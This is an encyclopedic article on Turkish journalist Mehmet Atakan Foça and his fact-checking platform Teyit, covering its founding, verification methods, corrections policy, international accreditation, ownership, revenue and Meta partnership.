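# Mehmet Atakan Foça, journalist and founder of the Turkish fact-checking platform Teyit

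## Foça's journalism career and the founding of Teyit

Mehmet Atakan Foça is a Turkish journalist best known for founding Teyit, an online platform that checks doubtful photos, videos and news stories circulating in Turkey. Teyit, which means "confirmation" in Turkish, went online on 26 October 2016, when Foça was in his mid-twenties. By 2023 it had 18 full-time staff and around 25 freelancers, Foça told the trade magazine Marketing Türkiye. His interviewer called Teyit the largest platform of its kind in the country.

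Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. When it is spread deliberately to deceive, it is usually called disinformation. Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing the result with its sources. In *The Function and Importance of Fact-Checking Organizations in the Era of Fake News*, Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu (2019) trace the first internet fact-checking sites to the United States in the early 2000s, where they tested suspicious political statements and news. They date the first European sites to the middle of that decade.

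Verification is a more specific job than that, and involves establishing whether a photo, video or report is what people say it is. The BBC's *Fake news in Turkey*, a November 2018 report, includes the example of a video that people shared as footage of Turkish jets blowing up Kurdish fighters in Syria. Checking a video like that requires finding out where the footage came from, which statistics can't establish. By contrast, the head of Doğruluk Payı ("Share of Truth"), another Turkish site, explained in Hürriyet Daily News' *Truth underrated in Turkish politics, says ‘Share of Truth’ head* that its staff look for measurable statements, and that about 75 percent of those they had checked concerned the economy.

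Teyit initially focused on verifying content such as photos and videos. Of the 164 items its editors analysed in the first half of 2018, Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu counted 79 photos and 40 videos. Saka (2017), who assessed Teyit for the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a unit of the Poynter Institute in the United States that sets standards for fact-checkers, observed that the whole emphasis was on verification "instead of" fact-checking. He recommended Teyit on the condition that the network did not see this as a problem. Foça says Teyit began focusing on politicians' own speeches in January 2023, shortly before that year's elections.

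### School newspaper to BBC Turkish

Foça grew up in Gelibolu, a small town on the Dardanelles. The main source for those years is *Mehmet Atakan Foca* (2017), a profile that Ashoka, an international network of social entrepreneurs, wrote when it elected him a fellow. According to Ashoka, the town had no bookstore. In high school he founded and led a political student group and started the school's first newspaper, which he funded with advertisements and with goods from local shopkeepers. He then studied political science in Ankara, at what Ashoka calls "a top university" without naming it.

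Foça's own biography, Superpeer's *Mehmet Atakan Foça*, has the fullest list of his early jobs. It starts in 2009, when he became a reporter for a local newspaper. He was about eighteen then, since Ashoka gave his age as 26 in 2017. In the summer of 2011 he interned at Bianet, a Turkish news site focused on human rights.

Foça's time at Bianet is the part of his early career that a former employer's archive confirms. His author page on the site, *Mehmet Atakan Foça*, lists five English-language articles. The first, from 1 August 2011, is about Turkey's limited application of the 1951 Geneva convention on refugees. That October he reported from a two-day meeting in Ankara where 800 delegates launched plans for a "People's Democratic Congress" of minorities, parties and unions. In February 2012 he wrote about 19 young demonstrators in Mardin whom police had beaten and driven towards a minefield;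 a deputy governor accepted that this involved torture but proposed no matching punishment. An article for World Refugee Day in June 2012 covered a draft law on health care for foreigners. The last, from August 2014, reports official figures showing that six in ten Turkish households had internet access. He therefore wrote for Bianet, at least occasionally, for three years after his internship began.

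His biography next lists him as editor of Refugee TV, a news site that Amnesty International Turkey had launched. The job fits the list above, which mentions refugees twice.

He spent the summer of 2013 in London at BBC Turkish. His biography describes this as an internship, while Ashoka writes that he "was soon landing positions in prestigious media agencies like BBC Turkish". The internship is better supported, because his biography gives a season, year and city, and people rarely understate their jobs in their own biographies. Ashoka was introducing him as a new fellow and gave neither a job title nor a date. Both versions probably originated with Foça, though, and neither comes from the BBC. By his account, he came across mobile journalism and debates about the future of the profession in London, and decided to work in that field.

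According to Ashoka, two experiences showed Foça the power of misinformation and of social media. At BBC Turkish, he published an unverified item on the website and realised how easy it was to spread wrong information. Ashoka does not say what the item was about or whether anyone corrected it. He later live-tweeted a lawsuit arising from a local revolt against a hydroelectric dam. Ashoka counts those tweets among the first examples of citizen journalism in Turkey.

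That last claim is hard to fit with the dates. If the BBC episode happened in the summer of 2013 and the lawsuit followed it, the tweets came after the Gezi Park protests, which began in Istanbul in May 2013 and spread across the country. Ashoka itself treats Gezi as the moment when social media became the main way news spread, and by then many people had reported from the streets on Twitter. Either the lawsuit came earlier than Ashoka's order of events implies, or the praise is overstated.

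### Checking claims on Twitter

Foça told Marketing Türkiye that he began checking claims on his Twitter account in 2014. Four years before that interview, he had instead told Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu that he did this during the many bombings of 2015 and 2016. People followed the news on Twitter then, he said, and in the hours after an explosion they tried to help each other but could not tell true information from false. He used his personal account to show that not everything they saw was true, and he gave talks on verification methods "here and there". He said he reached too few people this way, so "we aimed to make it professional and bring it to more people".

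The two accounts can both be right. If so, Foça was already checking claims before the bombings, which seem to have persuaded him that his Twitter account was too small for the job. Ashoka adds that he laid the groundwork for Teyit while still working as a journalist, then quit to do it full time.

According to his biographies, Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, gave him an award for this work on Twitter. They don't give the year, but in the speaker's note to *Derinlik* ("Depth"), a talk Foça gave in Turkish, the award comes before the founding of Teyit. bianet (2021) described that year's Transparency Awards as the seventh. If his award was one of these, and the organisation gave them every year, the series would have begun in 2015 and he would have won in 2015 or 2016.

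According to the same biographies, he led the Turkish translation of the *Verification Handbook*, a European Journalism Centre manual on checking online material in emergencies. Emre İlkan Saklıca, Teyit's head of editorial, summarised part of its advice in a lesson for trainee fact-checkers. Saklıca (2022) explains that in a crisis the public looks to news organisations, emergency services and state agencies for reliable information, but those bodies now have to turn to the public too, because a bystander is often the first to see and record an emergency. Journalists need to be able to gather reports that often contradict each other, check them, and base the result on more than one source.

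Credit for the translation is less clear than the biographies suggest. STGM's *Manual for verification* (2024), a library entry by a Turkish centre that supports civil-society groups, attributes it to the Korsan Parti Hareketi, or Pirate Party Movement, and does not mention Foça. He may well have led volunteers who worked under that name, but this is a guess, because his biographies do not mention the movement.

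Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu list the handbook and its sequel on investigative reporting among Teyit's publications, and note that its editors use the handbook's tools and principles in their investigations. In 2017 Teyit relied on the handbook so heavily that Saka asked the team to explain its methods on its own website instead of sending readers to the book.

### The launch in October 2016

Teyit's first article, "teyit.org in the Age of Pinocchio", was about the need to fight misinformation as social media gained importance. Teyit (2017), a report Foça edited on the platform's first year, gives the motive for the project as "the spreading of doubt and fear in times of crisis" and a shortage of sources that could meet people's need for reliable information. Turkey's recent crises included the bombings and, three months before Teyit's launch, the attempted coup of 15 July 2016.

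Teyit's staff later gave a more political explanation in the application that Uzunoğlu (2020) assessed for the IFCN. They cited frequent elections, bomb attacks and the state of the press. Mainstream media, they wrote, had lost their independence "day by day" to censorship and favouritism, and people needed checked information for their mental health and physical safety as well as for their right to know. Foça's 2017 foreword had not mentioned censorship. In both texts the founders were describing themselves to readers whose support they wanted, but the circumstances they cited were real. Ashoka described them in similar terms in 2017, when many experienced Turkish journalists and academics were in prison or had lost their posts.

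Ashoka also explains why social media and a weak press made each other worse. After Gezi, people turned to Facebook and Twitter for news that television and newspapers did not report. Those networks were split along Turkey's political, ethnic and religious lines, so false stories about the other side had a ready audience. Established outlets, which earned money from clicks, then took the most scandalous items from social media and published them as news. Ashoka says 64 percent of people used Facebook as their primary daily news source and 30 percent used Twitter, but cites no survey for either figure. Better evidence came after Teyit's launch. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2018, which Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu cite, 49 percent of Turkish respondents said they had come across stories that were completely made up for political or commercial reasons, against an average of 26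 percent across all countries surveyed. This measures what people believed they had seen, and in a polarised country some will have meant true stories they disliked.

Ashoka acknowledged that several groups besides Teyit were already verifying news regularly, and Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu name seven Turkish sites that called themselves verification platforms in 2019. Ashoka saw the role Foça gave readers as new. From the first day, his team asked readers to send in anything they doubted and set up contact lines for them.

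Teyit's first months support the idea that demand would follow crises. In early December 2016 about 18,000 people followed Teyit on Twitter, and readers sent in 794 reports that month. On 10 December bombs exploded in the Beşiktaş district of Istanbul, and readers asked about photos said to show the scene. On 22 December they asked whether the Islamic State had burned two Turkish soldiers. The monthly total was higher only in July 2017, the anniversary of the coup attempt, when it reached 999, but Teyit had more than 115,000 followers by then. December therefore had several times as many reports per follower. The novelty of the service may partly explain December's high volume, though Teyit attributes it to the explosions and attacks.

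Foreign journalists noticed Teyit early. Members of its team met the Ethical Journalism Network in London in February 2017, when Teyit was four months old. Law (2017), in *EJN meets with Turkey’s leading fact-checking group*, described Teyit as a reference site in Turkish and English that worked "particularly during situations of crisis".

### Who founded it

Most accounts name Foça alone as Teyit's founder. Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu write that he opened the site, and Sivil Sayfalar's *Social Entrepreneurs’ Network Ashoka Turkey Supports Fact-Checkers* (2018) calls him the "founder". In 2018 he told the IFCN, in a comment on Saka's (2018) assessment, that he was the company's only shareholder and also headed the association through which Teyit did its research. Teyit stated in the ownership section of its transparency report for the Journalism Trust Initiative, a scheme for certifying news organisations,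 that Foça was both the founder and the sole board member (JTI, 2022).

Yet the management directory in that JTI report lists "Gülin Çavuş - Co-founder" first. TechCamp's *Gülin Çavuş*, a speaker profile from a US government training programme, also lists her as co-founder, as well as head of strategy. Çavuş studied politics and international relations at Middle East Technical University and at Binghamton University in New York, reported for several news websites and worked as a press adviser in the Turkish parliament. She took part in a fellowship programme at the Uğur Mumcu Investigative Journalism Foundation in 2016 and received an IFCN fellowship in 2017.

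Çavuş was at Teyit within its first year or so. The 2017 report credits Foça as editor, and Çavuş and Ali Osman Arabacı with writing the case studies. The 2019 study lists her as an editor. Neither document lists her as a co-founder, which may mean that she received the title later, in recognition of early work, or only that the reports left it out. Foça's sole ownership doesn't rule her out as a co-founder, since people can start an organisation together while one of them holds the shares. He told Marketing Türkiye that "we" founded Teyit and that it began with a small team, but he did not say who was in it. On this evidence, Foça had the idea and is the legal founder. Teyit describes Çavuş as a co-founder, but her part in the launch is still undocumented.

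## How Teyit selects, checks and corrects claims

Readers report claims to Teyit, and its editors also find them while monitoring social media, news sites, television and newspapers. In 2017 readers could use Facebook, Twitter, a WhatsApp line or a form on Teyit's website. By 2023 Teyit had added Telegram and a website chat window. Once it has a claim, Teyit follows written rules, which Gül (2024) describes step by step in *Yeni Medyada Yalan Haber Olgusu ve Doğrulama Platformu Olarak Teyit.org* and which Teyit has also set out in its applications to the IFCN.

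### From report to verdict

Teyit collects readers' reports and its editors' own finds in Dubito (Latin for "I doubt"), an in-house tool for sorting them. In 2017 Dubito was still a trial version, and Teyit planned to make its code public later. Saka (2017) noted that Teyit gave no link to the software and warned that using it "might be problematic". He did not explain why, but presumably he was concerned that outsiders could not see how Dubito scanned the media, when Teyit promised readers that they could repeat its work.

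Editors then ask whether evidence could settle the claim. They drop predictions, interpretations and claims about events too far in the past to trace. They also drop accounts of private conversations, unless someone who wasn't there could establish what the speakers said.

Editors rank the remaining claims by importance, virality and urgency. A claim is important if it could affect people, groups, rights or democracy. It is viral if many people are already sharing it, though the threshold varies between platforms. Urgency applies in a crisis, when fear and anger run high, and editors can then take up a claim that has not spread far. Teyit counts disasters, elections, "systemic changes" and periods of increased polarisation as crises. Claims that meet none of these criteria go into an archive, where editors can return to them.

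The ranking leaves room for judgement, as some staff acknowledge. For *Hakikat Ötesi Çağda Profesyonel Bilgi Doğrulayıcılığı Kimliği*, Adıyaman (2022) interviewed three Teyit fact-checkers online in October 2021. One said they sometimes take up a false claim about Syrian or Afghan refugees before it has spread widely, because a vulnerable group may need priority, and did not regard this as taking sides. A colleague insisted that fact-checkers must never advocate for anyone. These views are compatible if neutrality means weighing evidence the same way whoever made the claim, but the choice of topics still reflects a view about who most needs protection.

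After editors choose a claim, the writer needs at least two pieces of evidence that agree and that anyone can look up. Teyit prefers open data on the internet, followed by official documents, unofficial documents, and statements from the person concerned or their lawyer. Expert opinion comes last, but Foça told Marketing Türkiye that Teyit consults experts on technical subjects such as medicine, engineering and law. If only one person or institution could confirm the claim, the writer asks them for a document. Teyit is more flexible when no such document could exist, but the writer still looks for a second piece of evidence.

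Teyit's fact-checkers do most of this work at a computer. To check claims about wildfires, they use recent satellite images and a NASA service that maps active fires. To check photos, they can run a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. In a video series on these methods, Teyit notes that Yandex, Bing and TinEye offer reverse image search, as well as Google.

Web pages change and posts disappear, so Teyit built teyit.link, a tool that saves a copy of a page with the date and time. Anyone can use it to preserve evidence. Teyit's finished articles link to their saved copies and list their sources in a separate section so that readers can follow the same steps, but Teyit withholds the names of sources who feel threatened.

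At least two editors other than the writer then read the draft. They first check whether the evidence is accurate and consistent, then review the language. Among other things, they try to avoid a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. In *Türkiyede Doğruluk Kontrolü ve Doğrulama Kuruluşları*, Ünver (2020) refers to studies suggesting that fact-checking can deepen the first impression disinformation makes, but adds that results differ between political cultures and media systems.

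Teyit publishes each fact-check with one of four verdicts: true, false, mixed or inconclusive. After publication, its staff keep checking the accounts and sites that spread the false claims. In 2023 a head of editorial, one editor and two writers made the editorial decisions. Teyit's rules keep the board, investors and funders out of these decisions. Foça was the sole board member in 2022, so the rules as written applied to him too.

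### How many claims Teyit checks

The Philippine news site Rappler (2019) repeats figures from Teyit's first year, which are the best available on what happens to readers' reports. Readers sent 7,628 messages, of which 3,820 reported doubtful content. Teyit checked about 610 of those reports (just over 16 percent) and left almost 2,400 (62.5 percent) unpublished because it lacked enough reliable evidence. Editors archived or excluded the rest.

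In July 2017 Teyit told the IFCN that 3,505 people had sent it almost 4,000 reports of false or suspicious news in six months, more than the later figure for the whole year. The earlier count probably included every message, while the later one included only those that contained a doubtful claim.

The 610 checked reports also cannot all have led to separate articles. Sivil Sayfalar put Teyit's total output at 413 analyses in April 2018, about 18 months after the launch. Several readers must often have sent in the same photo or story. The available counts of published analyses are fairly consistent for the early period:

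| Period | Analyses | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 174 | 29 | Teyit, in the file Saka assessed |
| October 2016 to April 2018 | 413 | 23 | Sivil Sayfalar |
| January to June 2018 | 164 | 27 | Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu |
| 25 October to 25 December 2023 | 140 | 70 | Gül |

Ashoka's 2017 profile of Foça credits Teyit with more than 200 cases a month. That is seven or eight times what Teyit was publishing, so the number is wrong as a count of published fact-checks. Ashoka may have counted every report that editors looked into, which would explain the difference. In the first year, the reports Teyit either checked or dropped for lack of evidence totaled about 3,000, or 250 a month.

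Teyit's output had roughly tripled by late 2023. Gül studied two months from that period, partly because the war between Israel and Hamas had intensified, so they may have been busier than usual. But output had already increased by 2020, when Uzunoğlu found that Teyit was publishing more than one report a day. By September of that year, it had debunked over 200 claims about the coronavirus.

Of the 140 items Gül analysed, Teyit had rated 116 false, 22 true, one mixed and one inconclusive. All 46 items about the war were false, as were 34 of the 36 about politics. By contrast, 12 of the 24 science items were true. Videos outnumbered photos by 82 to 26, whereas Ünal and Çiçeklioğlu had found about twice as many photos as videos in 2018. The two studies may have sorted items differently, but that would not fully explain such a large change.

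Gül also draws conclusions about the media from these figures, which is harder to justify. For example, 128 of the 140 items had circulated on X, formerly Twitter, and Gül concludes that the platform's measures against false news are inadequate. That may be true, but Teyit picks claims because they look doubtful and are already spreading, and its editors look for them on X, among other places. They cannot see inside closed messaging groups, and one fact-checker told Adıyaman that false claims on WhatsApp go unchecked for this reason. The sample therefore reflects what Teyit publishes and cannot be used to determine what share of posts on X are false, or whether X is worse than WhatsApp.

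Teyit's handling of unresolved claims is less clear. In 2020 it told the IFCN that when a check stalls, it publishes its findings so that readers can see where the work got stuck. Gül's sample contains only one inconclusive verdict, which suggests that this is rare. The fact-checker who raised the problem of WhatsApp also told Adıyaman that without enough evidence "we do not publish any analysis", however quickly the team has worked. Withholding an analysis protects Teyit from mistakes, but because Teyit can't reply to everyone, as it admits, many people who report a claim never find out what happened to it.

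### Corrections and the ombudsman

Teyit's corrections policy treats new information differently from mistakes. If new facts emerge after publication, editors add a dated note at the bottom of the article and do not announce it on social media. If someone suspects an error, Teyit reopens the check, though readers who request this must provide a source. If an error could change the verdict or be unfair to a person or institution, Teyit must post an apology on social media. It also promises to keep sharing an article whose verdict has changed until it has reached as many people as the original. If someone refutes an article through the courts and Teyit finds an error, it publishes the refutation and removes the article with a statement.

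In its first year, Teyit published an analysis of a photo that missed a second, very small flag in the picture. Teyit added the missing information, put "FIXED" in the title and pinned posts about the mistake to the top of its Twitter and Facebook pages for a week. Pinning the posts was a sensible way to reach the original readers, although the correction may not have reached all of them. Most corrections are less serious. In 2020, Teyit gave the recent example of an article that had called a British seagull a duck.

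In the application that Uzunoğlu (2023) assessed, Teyit reported various minor corrections over the previous year and one changed verdict, from mixed to false. Uzunoğlu found no major errors. A low number of changed verdicts could mean that the two-editor review works well, or that few people challenge the articles with evidence. The assessment can't fully establish which explanation is right, because an IFCN assessor reviews samples of published work and doesn't repeat every check.

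If Teyit and a Turkish newsroom can't resolve a dispute, Teyit consults Faruk Bildirici, a well-known Turkish press ombudsman (an independent person who examines complaints about journalism). With other publishers, Teyit looks for a mediator both sides accept, and uses Facebook's appeal process as a last resort.

Teyit described one such dispute in its application to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2023). In 2021 it had checked a viral allegation about the Presidency of Religious Affairs, the state body that oversees Turkey's mosques. Two news websites contacted Teyit about the accuracy of its article. Teyit reviewed the article, found nothing wrong and suggested sending the matter to the ombudsman, whom the application does not name. He compared the two sides' articles, judged Teyit's "almost perfectly accurate" and recommended that the websites revise their stories,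 which they did.

This is a good outcome for Teyit, and a rare case of a fact-check leading other publishers to change their articles. However, the account is Teyit's own. Teyit does not explain what the allegation was or why the article was not perfectly accurate, and the account does not include the ombudsman's or the websites' side. The process also depends on publishers' goodwill, because the ombudsman does not penalize those that refuse to take part.

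### Politicians, Azerbaijani and training

Teyit checked some political claims from early on. Before the June 2018 election, for instance, it examined a photo said to show the candidate Muharrem İnce dancing in a mosque. In 2020 Uzunoğlu still described Teyit's content as "mostly not politics-oriented", but in 2023 he praised it for becoming braver about controversial political claims when many fact-checkers were keeping to health and science.

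The change followed a new project on politicians' own statements. Teyit monitors party leaders, spokespeople and other influential politicians, including active ones with more than two million Twitter followers. Its staff follow rallies, television interviews, parliamentary speeches and party websites. They give priority to the subjects that matter most to voters in opinion surveys, such as the economy, migration and national security. They also prioritize climate and gender equality, which Teyit considers important for the country's long-term progress, and statements that could provoke anger or hate crimes. Teyit does not check personal accusations between politicians or claims about closed-door talks, because it cannot verify them from open sources.

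Foça told Marketing Türkiye that during the 2023 election campaign Teyit reached a conclusion on nearly 150 doubtful claims and found that politicians had made about 40 misleading statements. He said its audience was the largest in its history but gave no figure. To show that it treats parties alike, Teyit gave EFCSN a list of its articles on claims about both government and opposition. The list includes articles on a claim that the voting age had fallen to 18 under the ruling AK Party and a claim that the militant group PKK had declared support for two opposition parties. Teyit chose these examples itself, so they show that it checks claims about both sides, but not how evenly it does so.

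The campaign also brought deepfakes, which are videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered to show something that never happened. Foça cited a video in which the opposition candidate Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu appeared to speak English. He advised viewers to ask whether the scene was plausible and to look for unnatural expressions, gestures and lip movements, since most fakes at that time were crude. These checks work less well as fakes improve. Foça expected that anyone would soon be able to make deepfakes, but that detection tools would develop too. The rules Teyit sent to the IFCN in March 2023 have no separate procedure for AI-generated images or video, so the ordinary procedure applies. Tracing where a video first appeared can expose even a fake with no visible flaws.

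Teyit began working in Azerbaijani in 2020. By early 2023, it had issued no corrections in the language and offered no training in it. The 14 Azerbaijani articles it submitted to EFCSN were all about events or leaders outside Azerbaijan, mainly in Iran, Russia and the West, and some examined false or doubtful claims about the Iranian protests and the war in Ukraine. On that evidence, the Azerbaijani service helped readers judge foreign news but did little to check claims about politics in Azerbaijan.

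Teyit has offered training from early on. By April 2018 it had trained more than 300 journalists and worked with 1,000 university students on media literacy. It hired an education specialist in August 2020. In the first phase of a later project with a teachers' network, it worked with 39 teachers from 19 cities, who were to create materials and share them with colleagues and students. Another programme prepared university students to deal with disinformation before the 2023 election. These figures all come from Teyit or organisations reporting on it, and they measure how many people took part, not how much they learned.

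Teyit's fact-checkers told Adıyaman that there is far too much false information for organisations like theirs to check, so their articles explain the tools they used. If readers learn to run a reverse image search themselves, some claims won't need to reach an editor.

### Evidence of Teyit's effect on readers

One of the fact-checkers Adıyaman interviewed doubted that their work always reached the people who had believed a false claim, or persuaded them when it did. Comments under Teyit's posts suggested that some readers refused to accept the evidence, and the fact-checker thought persuasion was "very hard to measure". Another said that readers often ask who will verify Teyit, and that the answer is to point them to the open sources in each article.

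These interviews are useful as accounts of the job, but they lasted only about 63 minutes in total, and Adıyaman arranged them after contacting Teyit's managers. Three employees cannot represent the whole staff or its readers. Foça was more optimistic in 2023, when he told Marketing Türkiye that the number of people who fall for false information was gradually shrinking, though he cited no data.

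In 2020 Teyit ran a survey called "Measuring the Impact of Teyit" with support from KONDA, a Turkish polling company, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, affiliated with Germany's Green party. That September it told the IFCN that the survey report was in progress. Its 2023 application mentions neither the survey nor any findings, so it is unclear whether the report came out.

Teyit also ran an online survey during the pandemic on how people follow news and check information, but it did not measure the effect of Teyit's own articles. Teyit warned in its report that respondents were probably better educated and better paid than the average person in Turkey. Any study that recruited Teyit's followers would also have an unrepresentative sample, because they had already chosen to follow a fact-checker. A convincing test would need to show Teyit's articles to only some of the people who had seen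 a false claim, then compare what the two groups believed.

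## Ownership, funding and international accreditation

Teyit describes itself as a not-for-profit social enterprise. Turkish law has no legal form for this, so Teyit began as a project of an ordinary limited company, Dubium Bilişim Danışmanlık ve Ticaret. To support its not-for-profit claim, it gave the IFCN a copy of the company's decision not to distribute profits. Saka, who assessed the application in July 2017, saw this pledge as a way around the gap in the law. He confirmed Dubium's registration but gave it only a partial mark, because the company's papers listed fact-checking as one of many ways it could earn money. He found, however, that all of Dubium's visible activity was connected with Teyit.

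By the summer of 2018, a Teyit Media Research Association was also researching media and social media, while Dubium handled technology and training and owned the Teyit trademark. Saka accepted this arrangement, but he noticed that Foça owned the company and was the only member of its executive committee. Foça's promise not to take profits was therefore, in effect, a promise to himself. Saka thought this normal given the peculiarities of Turkish law, and suggested that Foça explain it briefly.

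In his reply, Foça said the team had been unsure until that year which structure suited Teyit best. He planned to rename the company in 2019, make it more transparent and admit other shareholders, who would be "people who work for teyit.org, not investors".

Only part of this plan seems to have happened, and it took longer than he expected. Teyit still had both a company and an association in September 2020. On 7 July 2021 Dubium became a joint-stock company called Teyit Medya A.Ş., according to the transparency report Teyit filled in for JTI. (The same report dates Dubium's founding to March 2022, which must be a mistake, since Dubium was already in the 2017 IFCN file.) In November 2021 Teyit told the IFCN that it now operated under this one company, but did not explain what had happened to the association. Its 2023 application still mentions the association's administrative team in a passage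 on editorial independence, but the wording is almost the same as in 2020, so Teyit may have forgotten to update it.

Teyit's 2022 answers to JTI do not mention the employee shareholders and name Foça, its sole board member, as its only owner. Asked about shareholders, Teyit said it had none. A joint-stock company must have at least one, so Teyit presumably meant that nobody besides Foça held shares. It added that it had no supervisory board, and that Foça owned no other company and was not active in any political party. These answers are Teyit's own account, and JTI warns readers that no third party had yet reviewed them.

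Sole ownership makes the profit pledge weaker than it sounds. Teyit repeated the pledge to the IFCN in 2023, and nothing suggests that Foça has broken it. But a board with one member could presumably reverse its decision. If employees held shares, they could at least object.

Foça's role in daily management is harder to establish. Teyit's 2022 list of managers does not include him. It names Çavuş and the heads of finance, editorial, education, communication and Factory, a programme that supports new groups working on misinformation. Foça may have handed the daily work to them, or Teyit may have thought it enough to name him as owner and board member. He still spoke for Teyit in January 2025, when he signed *In the aftermath of Meta’s decision; a letter from to followers*, which asked its supporters for money (Foça, 2025). Reporters that month called him Teyit's founder, but neither fact shows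 whether he still owns all of the company.

### Six assessments for the IFCN

To become an IFCN signatory, an organisation submits evidence that it meets each requirement of the network's Code of Principles. An outside assessor marks the evidence and recommends whether to accept the application, and the IFCN decides. Applicants can correct faults after the assessment. Acceptance is temporary. The badge that the IFCN issued to Teyit on 19 May 2023 was valid for one year (IFCN, 2023).

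Until 2019, assessors rated applicants as fully, partially or not compliant with each of 12 requirements. By 2020, the IFCN's code had 31 criteria. For example, applicants must have published at least one fact-check a week over the previous six months, or over the previous year in countries that already have several signatories. At least three quarters of their fact-checks must concern matters that could affect people's welfare. They must also name every source that provides 5 percent or more of their revenue.

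Teyit has gone through this process six times, and the assessor recommended it each time. In 2017 Saka's recommendation was "Accept with edits". Besides the company's registration, his reservations were that Teyit had no explicit rule on its employees' political ties and that its funding page gave details of only one source and listed no spending. Teyit then rewrote its staff rule, which earned it a full mark, and published its sources of income. A later version of the rules Teyit gives recruits forbids employees to express support for any party, politician or candidate.

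Saka called the 2018 application "nearly perfect". He gave it one partial mark, because Teyit had explained how it spent the money from its other funders but reported only the income from Facebook. Foça replied that the income was on the website, which Saka had already acknowledged, but he did not explain how Teyit had spent the money.

The next year a new assessor, Uzunoğlu (2019), gave Teyit full marks for funding. His only partial mark was for the page where readers could report claims, because it didn't say which kinds of claim Teyit could check. He also looked at the staff's social media posts from around the local elections of March 2019 and the repeat vote in June, and none of the staff seemed to have broken the rule on neutrality.

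He assessed Teyit three more times and found it compliant each time. Uzunoğlu (2020) described the application as uncomplicated. Uzunoğlu (2022) wrote that Teyit's work was still not enough to solve Turkey's political misinformation problem and that new organisations needed to enter the field. He also noted that people sometimes attack Teyit, but said that no objective data showed it to be politically biased. Uzunoğlu (2023) praised its conduct after that year's earthquake disaster.

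These assessments are better evidence than Teyit's descriptions of itself, because both assessors read Turkish, examined company documents and looked at published work. But they are less independent than assessments by six different people would be. Uzunoğlu carried out four in a row, and in 2023 he said he knew Teyit's editorial process from contact with its reporters and editors. That contact probably helped him understand the organisation, but it also made him less of an outsider.

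The assessors also depended on what Teyit chose to disclose. In 2020 the IFCN asked about any funding or support from political actors, including foreign ones. Teyit answered that it had no commercial or institutional relationship with the state, politicians or parties, and referred to its finance page. Elsewhere in the application, it said the Heinrich Böll Foundation had supported its impact survey. The foundation is affiliated with a German party and has no candidates in Turkish elections, so its support hardly counts against Teyit's neutrality, but Teyit should still have named it in its answer.

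In November 2021 Teyit told the IFCN that it had received no serious correction requests "from the general public" in the past 12 months. Yet two news websites challenged one of its 2021 articles, in the dispute that went to an ombudsman. Either the websites complained after Teyit applied, or Teyit did not count publishers as part of the public.

It is unclear whether Teyit is still an IFCN signatory. Its profile shows the badge as having expired on 19 May 2024 and lists no application after the 2023 one, but the IFCN had taken its site down for maintenance, so the profile may be out of date.

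### Membership of the European network

Teyit's European status is clearer. In February 2023 it applied to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which has its own code of standards. The assessors included Suncem Koçer and Arzu Geybulla, neither of whom had assessed Teyit for the International Fact-Checking Network (EFCSN, 2023). They asked for more information on several points, including one in the section on finances and conflicts of interest. That May, Teyit received a compliant rating on every required standard. The standards covered proof of registration, ownership and governance, so people outside Teyit have examined its ownership documents since 2018.

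One recommendation remained unresolved. Teyit said it protected its staff with online security tools and training on identifying harassment. Geybulla wanted to know what it did once it identified a case, and whether it employed a digital security expert. The EFCSN encourages but does not require such protection, so the gap did not affect Teyit's membership.

In December 2025 EFCSN listed Teyit as a verified member, working in Turkish and Azerbaijani. The listing matters for Teyit's income as well as its reputation. Meta told the Polish outlet XYZ that it works with fact-checkers certified by either EFCSN or IFCN (*Meta's fact-checking U-turn*). If Meta applies the same rule in Turkey, Teyit could remain eligible for its programme even without a current IFCN badge.

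### Revenue and staff

Teyit told JTI that its revenue in 2021 was about $500,000. Fact-checking services brought in 85 percent, grants 10 percent, and other sources, including training and donations, the remaining 5 percent. Teyit sells fact-checking courses to media organisations, companies and civil-society groups, but these figures imply that the courses earned no more than about $25,000 that year.

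The figures do not show how much came from Meta. Its payments were presumably counted under fact-checking services, so they were at most $425,000. In a letter of January 2025, Foça expected Meta's decision to cost Teyit at least half of its revenue, which gives a rough minimum for a later year. If Meta's share did not change much in between, it was between 50 and 85 percent of revenue. This estimate combines two statements made more than two years apart for different purposes, and Teyit's accounts could show something different.

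Teyit depended heavily on one customer. Readers had supported it before, but on a much smaller scale. In 2020 its crowdfunding campaign "Salgın Var! Yanlış bilgiye karşı aşı olun" ("There's an epidemic! Get vaccinated against false information") attracted 234 supporters. The project examined anti-vaccination myths in *Black Box*, a bestselling book by the journalist Soner Yalçın, and Teyit published the results on a separate website. Teyit became the first winner of an IFCN programme that matches crowdfunded money.

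Teyit did not tell the IFCN how much the campaign raised. At the time, Teyit had more than a million social media followers and over 20,000 newsletter subscriptions, so the campaign had about one supporter for every 100 subscriptions. This suggests that Teyit would struggle to replace several hundred thousand dollars a year with donations, although a campaign about one book is not a fair test of how many readers would pay to keep Teyit open.

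Teyit has counted its staff differently over the years. It reported 33 people in September 2020, including freelancers, and a team of 25 in November 2021, without saying whether any were freelance. By March 2023 it had 18 staff and 28 freelance writers, so the 2020 figure is comparable to the combined total of 46, not to the 18 staff. The full-time team shrank slightly, from 18 in 2023 to 15 in January 2025. Meta's announcement can't explain this decline because it had only just been made.

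### How the Meta partnership works

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its third-party fact-checking programme in December 2016. According to Lacourt (2025), in *[US] Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*, Mark Zuckerberg introduced it after critics accused the company of spreading misinformation around Donald Trump's first election. Meta pays outside organisations to review and rate posts instead of judging them itself.

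In his letter, Foça dates Teyit's partnership with Facebook's third-party fact-checking programme to 2018. Gültekin gives 2016 in *Meta shifts disinformation burden to users, ending third-party fact-checking program*, an article for a Turkish association that defends journalists in court. The later date is almost certainly right, because Teyit was only two months old when the programme began, and Facebook income appears in Saka's 2018 assessment but not in the 2017 one. Gültekin may have confused the start of the programme with the start of Teyit's part in it.

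Fact-checkers in the programme look for posts that are probably false, widely shared and likely to have consequences. They investigate with their own methods, then rate the post as false, manipulated, partially false, missing context, satire or true. Meta labels false posts and may show them to fewer people. Foça told Gültekin that Teyit verified the information but "Meta made the final decisions on whether to take action". Meta does control the platform, but a post would not have received the label without the fact-checker's rating.

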